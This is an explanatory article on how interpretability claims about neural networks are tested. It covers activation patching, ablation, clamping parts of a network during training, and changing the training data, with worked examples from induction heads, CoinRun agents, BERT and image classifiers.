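# Testing interpretability claims by changing what a model is trained on

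## What interpretability claims say and where they can be tested

Interpretability researchers try to explain a neural network's behaviour by what happens inside it. Many of their claims are about parts of the network, for example that a certain group of units detects coins in a video game, or that a certain pattern of activity makes a chatbot refuse a request. Researchers usually test such a claim on the trained network by switching the part off or overwriting its activity and watching what happens to the output. They can also change the training data, train again, and check whether the part changes as expected if the claim is true. This second method is slower and rarer, and it tests something slightly different.

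### Networks and their parts

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic with adjustable numbers called weights. During training, the network makes a prediction on an example, a loss function measures how wrong the prediction was, and an optimiser slightly adjusts every weight in the direction that would have lowered the loss. The weights stay fixed after training. Activations are the intermediate numbers the network computes between an input and its output, so they differ from input to input.

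A feature is a pattern of activity inside a network that represents a property of the input. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers look for patterns across many neurons. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) require that a feature's activity predict the property and that raising or suppressing that activity change the behaviour associated with the property. A circuit is a set of connected parts that together carry out an identifiable computation.

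A checkpoint is a copy of the network saved at one moment of training, from which training can resume. The seed is the number that fixes the random choices of a run, such as the starting weights, and different seeds give different networks. How much the networks differ depends on the level of description. In *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) cite work that followed circuits across checkpoints and model sizes and found that the high-level mechanisms stayed the same, while the individual neurons that took part in them fluctuated a good deal. They conclude that a statement about neuron 347 in layer 8 describes an accident of one network. Neuron 347 in a retrained network does not correspond to neuron 347 in the old one, so a claim tested by retraining has to name a kind of part that can be recognised in both networks.

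### Agents and rewards

In reinforcement learning, the network controls an agent that acts in an environment and receives a reward, a number measuring how well it did. The policy is the rule that turns what the agent observes into an action. Many agents also learn a value function, which estimates how much reward is still to come from the current situation. The curriculum is the order of the training examples or levels, often from easy to hard.

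CoinRun, a simple platform game introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), has all of these. The character starts at the far left of a level and the coin is at the far right, with obstacles in between that kill on contact. The only reward is a fixed amount for collecting the coin. A level ends when the character collects the coin or dies, or after 1,000 time steps. A generator can produce as many levels as needed, and their wide range of difficulty forms a natural curriculum.

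If the coin is always at the right end of the level, an agent that has learned to get the coin and an agent that has only learned to run right earn the same reward. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes agents that were trained on such levels and then placed in levels where the coin was somewhere else. They tended to miss the coin and run to the end. This happened less often the more frequently the coin was placed at random during training. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication with the same outcome.

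### Runtime claims and formation claims

Suppose someone examines an agent trained with coins in many positions and finds a unit that becomes active whenever a coin is on the screen. "This unit detects coins" is a runtime claim, which is about what a part of a trained network does when the network runs. "This unit arose because coins varied in position" is a formation claim, which is about which property of training caused a part to arise. The experiments with moved coins make the formation claim plausible but do not establish it, because they measured where the agent went and did not examine the unit.

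Either claim can be true while the other is false. If the researcher trained a new agent with the coin always at the right end, the same kind of unit could easily appear again, because seeing a coin would still predict a reward and the value function could use that. In that case, the unit would detect coins, but the variety of positions would have had nothing to do with its origin.

Suppose the new agent lacks the unit, as the formation claim predicts, but closer tests on the old agent show that the unit never detected coins. It became active when the agent had overshot something and had to turn back, and in the levels the researcher looked at, a coin happened to be on the screen at those moments. An agent needs such a unit only if coins can lie behind it, so the unit did arise because coins varied in position. The retraining experiment would have seemed to support both claims, even though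 "this part detects coins" is wrong.

In real networks, learning how a component developed during training has changed how researchers interpret it. Biderman and colleagues give the example of neurons in image classifiers that respond to a single class of image, which once seemed to be the natural units of explanation. Later work found that these neurons harm performance, and then that they are left over from early training. Someone who studied only the finished network could mistake them for mechanisms it relies on. Biderman and colleagues complain that most interpretability work examines what computations a model performs and seldom why those computations developed. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) makes the same distinction between studying finished models and studying how their algorithms emerge.

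Runtime claims also differ in strength. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses refusal as its example. If a pattern of activity predicts that a chatbot will refuse, this shows only that refusal can be read off the activations, since something earlier in the network might cause both the pattern and the refusal. If changing the pattern changes how often the chatbot refuses, the pattern has an effect, at least on the prompts that the researchers tried. It is harder still to show that a given change would have made the chatbot refuse a particular prompt that it had answered. Evidence for a weaker claim is never enough to establish a stronger one. Even the strongest of these claims takes the weights as given and doesn't explain how the refusal pattern got there.

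### Three places to intervene

In a finished network, researchers can remove a part's contribution (ablation), or replace its activity on one input with its activity on another and measure the change in output (activation patching). These operations test whether the network currently relies on the part for a given behaviour.

Researchers can hold chosen activity inside a network at set values throughout training. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, call this clamping. They took the idea from optogenetics, which neuroscientists use to control the activity of chosen neurons in living animals. Clamping shows which parts of a network have to develop for another part to form. Comparing checkpoints cannot show this, because it reveals only which changes happened together.

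The last place to test a claim is the training material. A training edit is a deliberate change to the data, environment or curriculum, followed by training or retraining with the rest of the procedure fixed. It shows which property of the material makes a part of the model arise. Researchers who study language learning call this method controlled rearing, which *Is Child-Directed Speech Effective Training Data for Language Models?* (2024) explains as manipulating the data while holding the model constant. Typical edits shuffle the order of sentences or, as *A systematic framework for generating novel experimental hypotheses from language models* (2024) describes, remove or modify chosen grammatical constructions. These studies mostly measure what the model can do afterwards, but a test of an interpretability claim must also examine the model's internals.

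Biologists reared animals in this way long before. *Development of the Brain depends on the Visual Environment* (Blakemore and Cooper, 1970) describes kittens that Hirsch and Spinelli raised with one eye seeing vertical stripes and the other horizontal ones. Of 21 neurons in the visual cortex that responded to elongated shapes, all but one preferred roughly the orientation that their eye had seen. Other early results conflicted, according to *Sparse Coding Can Predict Primary Visual Cortex Receptive Field Changes* (Hunt, Dayan and Goodhill, 2013), but later experiments found that the familiar orientation takes up more of the cortex than usual, from about 60% more to several times as much. Yet *Does experience provide a permissive or instructive influence* reports that cats and ferrets have neurons selective for orientation as soon as their eyes open, and that ferrets raised in the dark have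 them too. Experience therefore changes how much cortex each orientation gets but does not create the selectivity.

### The induction head

Many of the experiments on how parts form concern one small circuit in language models. A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Most language models are transformers, which use attention heads for part of this work. For each token, a head divides a fixed amount of attention among that token and the ones before it, and copies information from the tokens that receive attention.

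An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. In the sequence A B ... A, the head at the second A attends to B and makes B more likely as the next token. After "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it favours "sat". Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) explain in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* why this takes two heads in different layers. A head attends by comparing the current token with each candidate, and B alone doesn't show that A came before it. So a previous-token head in an earlier layer first records at each position which token preceded it. The induction head can then find the position marked "preceded by A", which holds B. Unlike a memorised table of common word pairs, this rule works for any A and B, including pairs that never occurred in training.

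To find induction heads, researchers feed the model a sequence of random tokens and then repeat it, so that knowledge of ordinary text doesn't help. A head's prefix-matching score is its average attention from each repeated token to the token that came right after the earlier occurrence. If the sequence occurs just twice, a perfect head scores 1. Olsson and colleagues used 25 random tokens, repeated four times, and *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) used a repeated sequence of 50. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) applied the score to the language model Llama-3-8B. About 3% of the model's 1,024 attention heads scored 0.3 or more, and the best scored 0.98.

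The prefix-matching score covers only half of the definition, because an induction head also has to copy. The 2024 study argues that a high score is enough to identify induction heads. This is probably a fair shortcut, but Olsson and colleagues found a few heads in their larger models that matched prefixes well and then made the token they attended to less likely. Singh and colleagues used a simpler measure. They trained small transformers on sequences such as A 0 B 1 A, where 0 and 1 are labels, and subtracted the last A's attention to the wrong label, 1, from its attention to the right label, 0.

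These heads seem to support in-context learning. In the broad sense, this means that a model's predictions improve as it reads more of a text. Olsson and colleagues measure it as the loss on the 500th token minus the loss on the 50th, averaged over many texts, so a more negative number means more in-context learning. In a narrower sense, common in experiments with artificial data, it means learning a task from a few examples in the prompt. Singh and colleagues assign the labels at random in every sequence, so the model has to look them up in the context. The opposite is in-weights learning, where the model stores the answer in its weights during training.

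Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training and found that, in every model with more than one layer, induction heads form in a narrow window early in training, at the same time as in-context learning improves sharply. In small attention-only models, ablating these heads removed much of the in-context learning. For large models, they call their evidence correlational. Even a clean ablation supports only a runtime claim. As Barez and colleagues point out, it shows that the model needs the head at that checkpoint, but not whether the circuit's formation caused the ability to develop. To investigate this, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that the circuit fits into a single layer. One-layer models then acquired in-context learning that they otherwise never develop.

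That experiment did not change the training data. The paper had also speculated about how long a context a model needs before induction heads can form. In a comment published with the paper, Tom Lieberum, a master's student who looked for induction heads in public models, suggested that the minimum generally depends on how useful induction is for the data, rather than on the model. He had seen induction arise easily with contexts of only four tokens in an artificial dataset. His suggestion is a formation claim, and testing it requires training on different data.

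## Activation patching and weight ablation in a trained network

Training new models to test a claim is slow, so researchers mostly rely on activation patching and ablation instead. Each test needs only a few runs of the trained network, so researchers can feasibly test every part in turn.

### How patching works

Patching starts from two inputs that differ in one respect. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". Both are English statements about a landmark's location, and only the landmark differs.

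The researcher first runs the model on the Colosseum prompt (the clean run) and saves its activations, then runs it on the Louvre prompt (the corrupted run). The researcher then runs the Louvre prompt again, but replaces the activations at one part of the model with those saved from the clean run and lets the later layers compute as usual. If this makes the model more likely to answer "Rome", that part carries information about the landmark that affects the answer. The researcher repeats this for every part of interest.

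To measure the effect, researchers mostly use logits, the scores that a language model gives to all possible next tokens before it converts them to probabilities. The logit difference here is the logit of "Rome" minus the logit of "Paris". Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, gives the usual normalised score:

recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Suppose the logit difference is 3 in the clean run, −1 in the corrupted run and 2 in the patched run. The clean and corrupted runs differ by 4, and the patch recovers 3 of that, so it has restored 0.75 of the effect. Asiaee limits the score to between 0 and 1, so it doesn't show when a patch pushes the logit difference below its corrupted value or above its clean value.

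The recovery score depends on the measure used. If "Rome" and "Paris" were the only possible answers, the same three logit differences would give "Rome" a probability of 95%, 27% and 88%, and recovery measured in probability would be about 0.9. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer logit differences because the parts of a transformer add to the logits, whereas an extra 2 logits can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. They also warn of false positives. In the corrupted run the model gives the wrong answer a high probability, so a patch that simply damages the model lowers that probability and raises the score. Looking at the two logits separately helps to detect this.

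If either of two parts is enough to produce the behaviour, each can score 1, so a recovery of 0.75 does not mean that a part accounts for three quarters of the behaviour. The score also concerns only the difference between the two prompts. With "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of", patching can find parts that process the person, but it will miss any part that registers that the answer must be a country, because both prompts require a country.

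### Ways of removing a part

Ablation needs no second prompt, but it does need a replacement for the part's activity. Zero ablation sets the activity to zero. This is simple but somewhat arbitrary, since zero has no special meaning inside a network and later layers may never have received it from that part. Mean ablation uses the part's average activity over a dataset, which removes what varies between inputs and keeps what is constant. Resample ablation uses the part's activity on some other input. The result depends on which input the researcher picks, so the researcher has to average over several. In most situations, Heimersheim and Nanda recommend taking the replacement from a chosen second prompt, because this changes one property at a time and tends to keep the activity closer to what the network normally encounters.

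Researchers can also edit the weights. Setting all of an attention head's output weights to zero permanently zero-ablates the head for every input. A rank-one edit is more selective. It replaces a weight matrix W with W + abᵀ, where a and b are vectors, so the layer adds a to its output in proportion to the dot product of its input with b, and otherwise works as before. Researchers have also edited the weights of CoinRun agents by hand. All of these interventions are made after training, unlike experiments that keep an ablation in place while the network trains.

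### Necessary and sufficient parts

Denoising copies clean activity into a corrupted run to show whether a part's activity is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Noising copies corrupted activity into a clean run to show whether the part's activity is necessary to maintain the behaviour. Resample ablation is a form of noising. Denoising and noising can give quite different results.

Suppose part C works only if parts A and B both send it the right signal. Restoring only A or only B in the corrupted run has no effect because the other is still wrong, so denoising finds only C. Noising finds all three because corrupting any one of them breaks the behaviour. If C needs only one of the two signals, denoising finds all three parts, while noising misses A and B because C still works when just one of them is corrupted.

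Heimersheim and Nanda use an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" to show that a component can be "sufficient" and still depend on earlier ones. A previous-token head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination. When the corrupted prompts are random words, noising shows that the head and the neuron are both necessary, but denoising picks out only the neuron. The neuron still depends on the head, because its saved activity comes from a run in which the head had already copied "Nobel". Denoising any late component likewise restores everything that earlier components contributed to it.

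### Compensation by later layers

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that ablating one part of a network often changes how the rest behaves, which makes it harder to measure how much that part matters. They studied a 7-billion-parameter version of the language model Chinchilla. Like other transformers, it alternates attention layers with MLP layers (multilayer perceptrons), which process the activity at each token separately. They gave it 1,209 prompts that require a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played, and ablated each layer in turn by replacing its activity with activity from 15 other prompts.

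For each layer they compared the direct effect with the total effect. The direct effect is what the layer's output adds to the logit of the model's preferred answer. The total effect is how far that logit falls when they ablate the layer and let the later layers respond. For most layers and prompts the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, since ablating a layer also deprives later layers of that layer's output.

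The later layers were compensating for the ablation. When McGrath and colleagues ablated attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed much more to the answer. Some late MLP layers normally lower the preferred answer's logit, and they lowered it less after an ablation. In the middle of the network, where compensation was strongest, these two responses together restored about 70% of the drop in the logit. Ablating a layer that adds 1 to the logit would then make it appear to add only 0.3. Heimersheim and Nanda find this somewhat reassuring, since an effect of 0.3 is usually still visible. Even so, a weak ablation effect is poor evidence that a part is unimportant, and McGrath and colleagues suggest that other layers may compensate more fully for the more important parts.

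### Patching a single direction

Features are usually patterns across many neurons, so researchers want to patch one pattern without changing the rest of a layer's activity. The activity can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per neuron, and a pattern as a direction v in that space. To patch the pattern, researchers measure how far the activity extends along v on each of the two inputs, then move the activity being patched along v until the two values match.

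*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that such a patch can work through a route that the network never uses. The paper's simplest example is a network with three hidden units. For an input x, the units hold x, 0 and x. The output is twice the second unit plus the third, so the network returns x. The first unit is disconnected from the output, and the second is dormant, meaning that it could affect the output but is always 0.

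Patching from the input 5 into the input 1, along the diagonal between the first two units, changes the activity from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Replacing the value in the third unit, the only one the network uses, would give the same output. The patch has this effect because the disconnected unit differs between the two inputs and the dormant unit affects the output.

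Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 Small. If a sentence introduces Mary and John and then breaks off after "John gave a bottle of milk to", the model continues with "Mary". In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues traced this behaviour to heads in layers 7 and 8, which signal the position of the repeated name, and heads in layers 9 to 11, which use the signal to copy the other name. They found no significant contribution from the MLP layers. Makelov and colleagues took MLP layer 8, which lies between the two groups of heads, and searched for the direction along which patching best switches the answer to "John". They did the same in the residual stream, the running total that every layer adds its output to and later layers read from.

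The table shows the percentage by which each patch reduced the logit difference between the right and wrong names. At 100%, the two names have equal logits on average, and a negative number means the patch increased the difference in favor of the right name.

| What they patched | MLP layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The direction they found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected component | 13.5% | 127.5% |
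| The entire activity | −8% | 123.6% |

In the residual stream, all three patches have similar effects. In the MLP layer, most of the effect depends on activity that cannot reach the output, and it vanishes when the patch covers the whole layer. The layer has 3,072 neurons but writes into only 768 dimensions, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of its activity are disconnected from the output. The search found a more effective direction even after the researchers had replaced the layer's weights with random numbers.

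Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who developed the search method, disagreed in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They applied the test in the table's second row to the small network and found that the third unit, which does carry the signal, fails it. Part of that direction is also disconnected, and without that part the patch from 5 into 1 gives 1.8 instead of 5. They regard the supposed illusions as ordinary facts about the geometry of a network's activity. They also consider the evidence from GPT-2 weak, because the patch that scored 46.7% changed only 4.2% of the model's answers. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this point. They argue that several parts usually contribute to an answer, so a part that consistently shifts the balance halfway matters even if it rarely changes the answer on its own.

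Wu and colleagues are right that the second-row test can reject a correct explanation. But their objection doesn't apply to patching the whole layer or randomising its weights, which are separate checks. The two groups also largely agree about this layer. Wu and colleagues repeated the search, got about 4% in the MLP layer against 70% in the residual stream, and concluded that the MLP layer carries hardly any information about the position of the names. A successful patch along a direction found by search is not enough to show that the network uses that direction.

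### Where a fact is and where an edit works

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether the place where patching locates a fact in a network is also the best place to change it. They used 652 facts that GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, could complete correctly. To locate a fact, they added random noise to the subject of the prompt, such as "Paris" in "Paris is located in". They then restored the clean activity of five neighbouring MLP layers at a time and measured how much of the right answer's probability came back. Separately, they edited single layers with ROME (Meng and colleagues, 2022), which makes a rank-one edit to an MLP layer so that the model gives a chosen false answer.

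At layer 6, where ROME makes its edits by default, the correlation between the localisation result and edit success was −0.13. In most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer accounted for 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the localisation result raised this only to 94.8%.

These figures probably exaggerate the mismatch a little. ROME's average score was above 96% of the maximum in every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for localisation to predict. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods, and tasks such as erasing or strengthening a fact. The choice of layer explained much less of the variance there, yet localisation still added at most 3.2 percentage points to the explained variance.

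They conclude that patching shows where information about the fact passes through the network, while editing shows where one can override it. Makelov and colleagues explain how an edit could succeed in a layer that had no part in recalling the fact. They found that a patch along a single direction can often approximate a ROME edit, and that the patch's score fell below 0.001 once they removed the disconnected component. An edit can therefore work by opening a dormant route in such a layer. Its success shows that the layer can control the answer, but not that it did so before the edit.

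### Unstated assumptions and statistical tests

More recent work tries to make such problems visible in advance. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, call on researchers to state their identification assumptions, the conditions under which a measured effect would establish the causal claim. They name three for activation patching:

- The parts under study account for all the causal routes to the behaviour. Backup heads violate this.
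- The patch does not activate a dormant route, as it did in the MLP layer of GPT-2.
- The metric reflects the property that the claim is about. Makelov and Wu disagreed over this when one counted shifts in the logits and the other counted changed answers.

Lin and Liu examined ten interpretability papers and found that none had a section on these assumptions, although six discussed some of them. Five presented a score, such as the effect of an ablation, as support for a causal claim without saying what else would have to be true. Lin and Liu picked the papers deliberately, so the counts illustrate the habit but don't measure how common it is. A follow-up with 30 papers also found no such section, but it adds little because the coders worked from abstracts and basic details, which would rarely reveal a section in the main text.

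Many studies also report only a single average, which leaves open whether the result is due to chance. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, put six published circuits through three strict tests. The circuit alone should perform as well as the full model, the model without the circuit should retain nothing relevant to the task, and the circuit should have no superfluous connections. The two circuits that programmers had written into a network passed all three tests, but the four from trained transformers each failed at least one. The induction circuit failed only the comparison with the full model, and a circuit that completes documentation in computer code passed only the test for superfluous connections. The circuit for Mary and John and one for comparing years failed all three. Passing a test means only that it detected no departure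 from the ideal. The failures don't discredit the four circuits, which still did far better than randomly selected connections would be expected to.

Asiaee treats a patching score as an estimate of an average over a stated population of prompts and interventions, and puts a confidence interval around it. The simplest method requires ln(2/δ) / (2ε²) tests, where ε is the margin of error and δ is the accepted risk of being wrong. A margin of 0.05 at 95% confidence requires 738 tests. This holds only if the researcher fixes the number beforehand. In practice, people watch the results come in and stop when they look convincing, so Asiaee also provides intervals that remain valid however often one checks. The estimate applies only to the stated population. An explanation that holds when researchers swap a tenth of a network's internal variables may fail when they swap half.

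A narrow interval still doesn't show that a method has found the right circuit, and in an ordinary model nobody knows the right circuit. In *INTERPBENCH*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) therefore trained 86 small transformers to contain circuits they had specified. They patched the networks during training and penalised them if a patch inside the circuit had the wrong effect or a patch outside it had any effect. They then compared five automatic methods for finding circuits on 16 of these networks. One method, a fast approximation to patching, did poorly in its basic form, but a refined version was among the best.

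### Questions about training

Gupta and colleagues know why their circuits exist, because they trained for them. Patching and ablation cannot show why a circuit exists in an ordinary network. For example, McGrath and colleagues find it puzzling that a model compensates for the loss of a layer, since this loss never happens when the model runs normally. Wang and colleagues had suspected dropout, a training technique that switches off units at random so that a network learns not to depend on any one of them. But McGrath and colleagues found compensation in Chinchilla, which DeepMind had trained without dropout. They conjecture that training occasionally breaks parts of a network, which would favour networks with backups. Further ablations of the finished model could not settle this, because it is a claim about how the backups formed.

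These methods also cannot show whether an account would hold for another training run, which researchers can only find out by training again. Asiaee's intervals narrow as the researcher tries more prompts and interventions, but they still cover only one network with fixed weights. With a different seed, the head that served as a backup in GPT-2 Small might have become the main one, or the work might have been divided differently.

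## Holding parts of a network fixed while it trains

Researchers can study how a circuit forms by constraining part of the network during training and comparing the result with an ordinary run on the same data. To constrain part of the network, they can clamp its activity or add a penalty term to the loss. The penalty makes the optimiser reduce some internal property, such as the attention between certain words, along with the prediction error. Reversing the penalty's sign rewards the property instead.

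### Training with a single head

Singh and colleagues trained transformers with two layers of eight attention heads each and no MLP layers. The networks saw sequences such as A 0 B 1 A, where the letters stand for images of handwritten characters from the Omniglot dataset and the numbers are their labels. The task was to give the label of the last image. There were 50 characters and five labels, and the labels were assigned to characters at random in each sequence.

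The network soon learned to guess between the two labels in the sequence, which gives 50% accuracy. The loss plateaued for a while, then dropped suddenly as induction heads formed in the second layer. Accuracy rose to 99.99%, and the network also handled characters and pairs of labels that were not in the training data.

All eight second-layer heads behaved to some degree like induction heads. Removing the strongest, Head 3, from the trained network lowered accuracy by about 1%, and removing any other single head made almost no difference. When Singh and colleagues kept only one head and removed the other seven, Head 3 reached 98% accuracy and Head 2 reached 75%. The seven heads other than Head 3 together also reached about 98%. The heads' effects add together, and the heads can largely replace one another, much like the layers in Chinchilla that compensated for ablations.

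To test whether the network needed several heads to learn the task, Singh and colleagues switched off seven of the eight heads from the start of training, and repeated this for each head. The network learned the task almost perfectly with any single head, but later than with all eight, so the extra heads speed up learning but aren't necessary for it. It learned fastest with head 3, which may be why that head became the strongest in the full network. The other heads didn't follow this pattern. Head 1 was the second to emerge in the full network but the third slowest alone, so how soon a head forms seems to depend partly on the other heads.

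### Why the loss drops suddenly

Singh and colleagues explain the sudden drop by several parts of the circuit that are useful only in combination. They illustrate this with a model that learns the product of three vectors, but single numbers show the same thing. Suppose the output is a × b × c, the target is 1, and the loss is

½ (1 − abc)²

Training then changes a at a rate proportional to (1 − abc) × bc. If all three numbers start at 0.01, the rate is about 0.0001, and b and c change just as slowly. None of them can grow quickly until the others have grown, so the loss hardly moves for a long time and then falls fast. Holding b and c at 1 changes the rate for a to 1 − a, which is 0.99 at the start, so the loss falls exponentially from the beginning. Holding only c at 1 shortens the slow period but doesn't remove it.

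This suggests dividing up a real circuit by clamping more and more of it until what remains is learned smoothly. Singh and colleagues did this for the circuit that contains Head 3. They clamped matching by fixing the head's attention at 1 on the correct label and 0 everywhere else, and copying by using the head's attention to each label directly as the network's score for that label. They clamped the first layer by supplying the second layer with what perfect previous-token heads would have given it.

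| What they clamped | What the network still had to learn | How the loss fell |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The whole circuit | Long plateau, then a drop over about 200,000 iterations |
| Attention to the previous token | Everything else | Much the same |
| The first layer | Matching and copying | Plateau, then a drop over about 75,000 iterations |
| Copying | The first layer and matching | Short plateau, then a drop over about 50,000 iterations |
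| The first layer and copying | Matching | Close to a smooth curve |
| The first layer and matching | Copying | Smooth curve |

They conclude that three subcircuits interact to produce the drop. One records the previous token in the first layer, one matches the current character to its earlier occurrence, and one copies the label to the output. Earlier researchers had concentrated on matching and often assumed that copying was easy.

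The division also helped explain why adding either characters or labels delays the drop in an unclamped network. With the other subcircuits clamped, more characters slowed matching but not copying, and more labels slowed copying but not matching.

Checkpoints from an ordinary run would not have revealed these subcircuits. When Singh and colleagues gave each checkpoint a perfect matching pattern, the loss still dropped suddenly from one checkpoint to the next, because the unfinished parts of the circuit had held back copying as it developed alongside them. In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) also intervened on attention while training small transformers on algorithmic tasks, which considerably changed the length of the plateau.

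Fixing weights is simpler than clamping activity, but it gave misleading results when Singh and colleagues tried it. They took trained first layers from networks with three different seeds and trained a new second layer on each. The new layer learned much faster when its starting weights came from the same seed as the first layer. All three first layers did the same job but wrote their results into different directions of the residual stream.

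Exchanging weights works better within a single run. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues did this in a follow-up, *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025). They trained similar transformers on sequences in which each character always had the same label. The networks first relied on induction, and later used memorized pairings to pick the character's label from those in the sequence. Putting the second layer from the end of training into earlier checkpoints hardly changed their behaviour, provided the induction heads had already formed. The strategy changed because first-layer heads stopped attending to the previous token. The second-layer heads served both strategies, so "induction head" described their function for only part of training.

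The main clamping results held across five seeds, but the networks were tiny, and an ordinary run took about seven minutes on a laptop. Clamping also requires researchers to know what a perfect version of each part would compute. They know this for induction, but it is hard to see how they could clamp a part whose function is still in doubt.

### Penalising attention to grammar

A penalty requires only a measure of the property it targets. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023) used one on BERT, a language model that learns to fill in hidden words from the words on both sides. Some of BERT's attention heads specialise in grammatical relations, such as the one between a verb and its object. In ordinary training, this syntactic attention appeared abruptly, and soon afterwards the model improved sharply on BLiMP, a test that pairs an acceptable sentence ("These patients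 do respect themselves") with an unacceptable one ("These patients do respect himself").

The order of events suggests that the grammatical ability depends on the attention pattern. However, across 25 BERT models with different seeds, Chen and colleagues found no correlation between syntactic attention and BLiMP scores. They therefore changed the loss to

prediction loss + λ × syntactic attention

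where syntactic attention is the largest attention weight that any head places between two grammatically linked words, added up over all such pairs. A positive λ suppresses it and a negative λ promotes it. The table gives averages over three seeds. Guessing would score 50% on BLiMP.

| Syntactic attention | Loss at 100,000 steps | BLiMP | Loss at 300,000 steps | BLiMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 74% | 1.55 | 75% |
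| Promoted | 2.39 | 74% | 2.17 | 77% |
| Suppressed | 2.02 | 67% | 1.76 | 62% |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% | 1.55 | 76% |

Suppression lowered the grammar score, but it also made the model worse at predicting words in general, so the low score might only reflect general damage to the model. The promoted models are evidence against this, because their loss was even higher but their grammar was no worse. Promotion didn't clearly improve grammar either, given standard errors of up to 5 percentage points at 300,000 steps. Chen and colleagues suggest that syntactic attention only has to pass some threshold, which could also explain why they found no correlation across seeds.

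The suppressed models learned something else. Their loss began to drop at around 6,000 steps, earlier than in ordinary training, and they seemed to rely more on distant words. When Chen and colleagues lifted the penalty well before this change, syntactic attention appeared sooner and more strongly than usual, but when they waited until long afterwards, it never surged. The results were worst when they lifted the penalty midway through the change. They also acknowledge that the penalty may have suppressed something closely related to syntactic attention, and that grammar may depend on that instead.

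A language model's word predictions can be used to predict how long people take to read each word. These reading-time predictions improve early in training, then start to get worse at about the time induction heads and syntactic heads appear. Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, used both ablation and a training penalty to test whether these heads cause the decline. Ablating individual heads improved the fit to reading times in some models but not in others. A penalty that kept specialised heads from forming reduced the later decline. Aoyama and Wilcox conclude that the heads worsen the fit mainly by changing what the model learns afterwards, which ablating a finished model cannot undo.

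### Neurons that prefer one class

Ablation studies disagreed about whether image classifiers need their class-selective neurons, the ones that respond mostly to one class of image. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, point out that ablation cannot show whether a network had to learn such neurons at all. They measured a neuron's selectivity as

(m − r) / (m + r)

where m is its average activity for its preferred class and r its average activity for the other classes. This is 0 for a neuron that responds equally to all classes and 1 for one that responds to a single class. They then added the network's average selectivity to the loss, as a penalty or a reward, and trained 20 networks for each setting.

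In ResNet18, an image classifier trained on small images from 200 classes, a moderate penalty on selectivity reduced its average from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. A stronger penalty reduced selectivity to 0.12, with about the same accuracy as no penalty. In ResNet20, a similar network trained on a simpler dataset, selectivity could be reduced to a twentieth of its usual level with a loss of about 2 percentage points in accuracy. These networks evidently did not need most of the selectivity they normally learn. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy even at the smallest setting tried, and at a high setting ResNet18's accuracy fell to about 25%.

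Networks may learn class selectivity because it helps early in training. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, followed a larger classifier, ResNet-50, through 90 epochs (passes through the training images). Selectivity in the early and middle layers rose sharply in the first epoch and fell again over the next few. They penalised selectivity in these layers with a weight of 20, compared with 1 in the most accurate networks of Leavitt and Morcos. Networks penalised from the start did much worse throughout training, while those penalised only after one epoch or later did almost as well as networks without the penalty.

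Ranadive and colleagues infer that these neurons are essential in the first epoch and remain afterwards without being needed. Their ablations offer some support, since removing the most selective neurons did more harm early in training than late. But removing random neurons from the same layers did even more harm at every stage. When the penalty covered only the first few epochs, the networks took 20 epochs or more to recover, but they could still learn after missing that early period. A penalty this strong may also disrupt a network that has barely begun to learn, whatever property it targets. Penalising an unrelated property equally strongly would help to distinguish the two explanations.

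### Ways around a constraint

A constraint acts on the suspected mechanism more directly than a change of data, which can alter many other things the network learns. But the network may carry out the same computation in a form the constraint doesn't cover. Leavitt and Morcos considered this possibility because their penalty applies to single neurons, so a network could satisfy it by spreading the same selectivity across combinations of neurons. They searched for the most selective combinations and found that these also became less selective as the penalty increased. In the last two convolutional layers, however, the penalty had little effect on the selectivity of these combinations, so some of the selectivity there may have moved from single neurons to combinations.

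Clamping can have the same problem. When Singh and colleagues forced one second-layer head to attend only to the wrong label, the network still learned the task by copying both labels from the context and then subtracting the wrong one. A clamp can also remove more than researchers intended. Forcing every first-layer head to attend to the previous token greatly slowed learning, probably because some of those heads normally help with copying.

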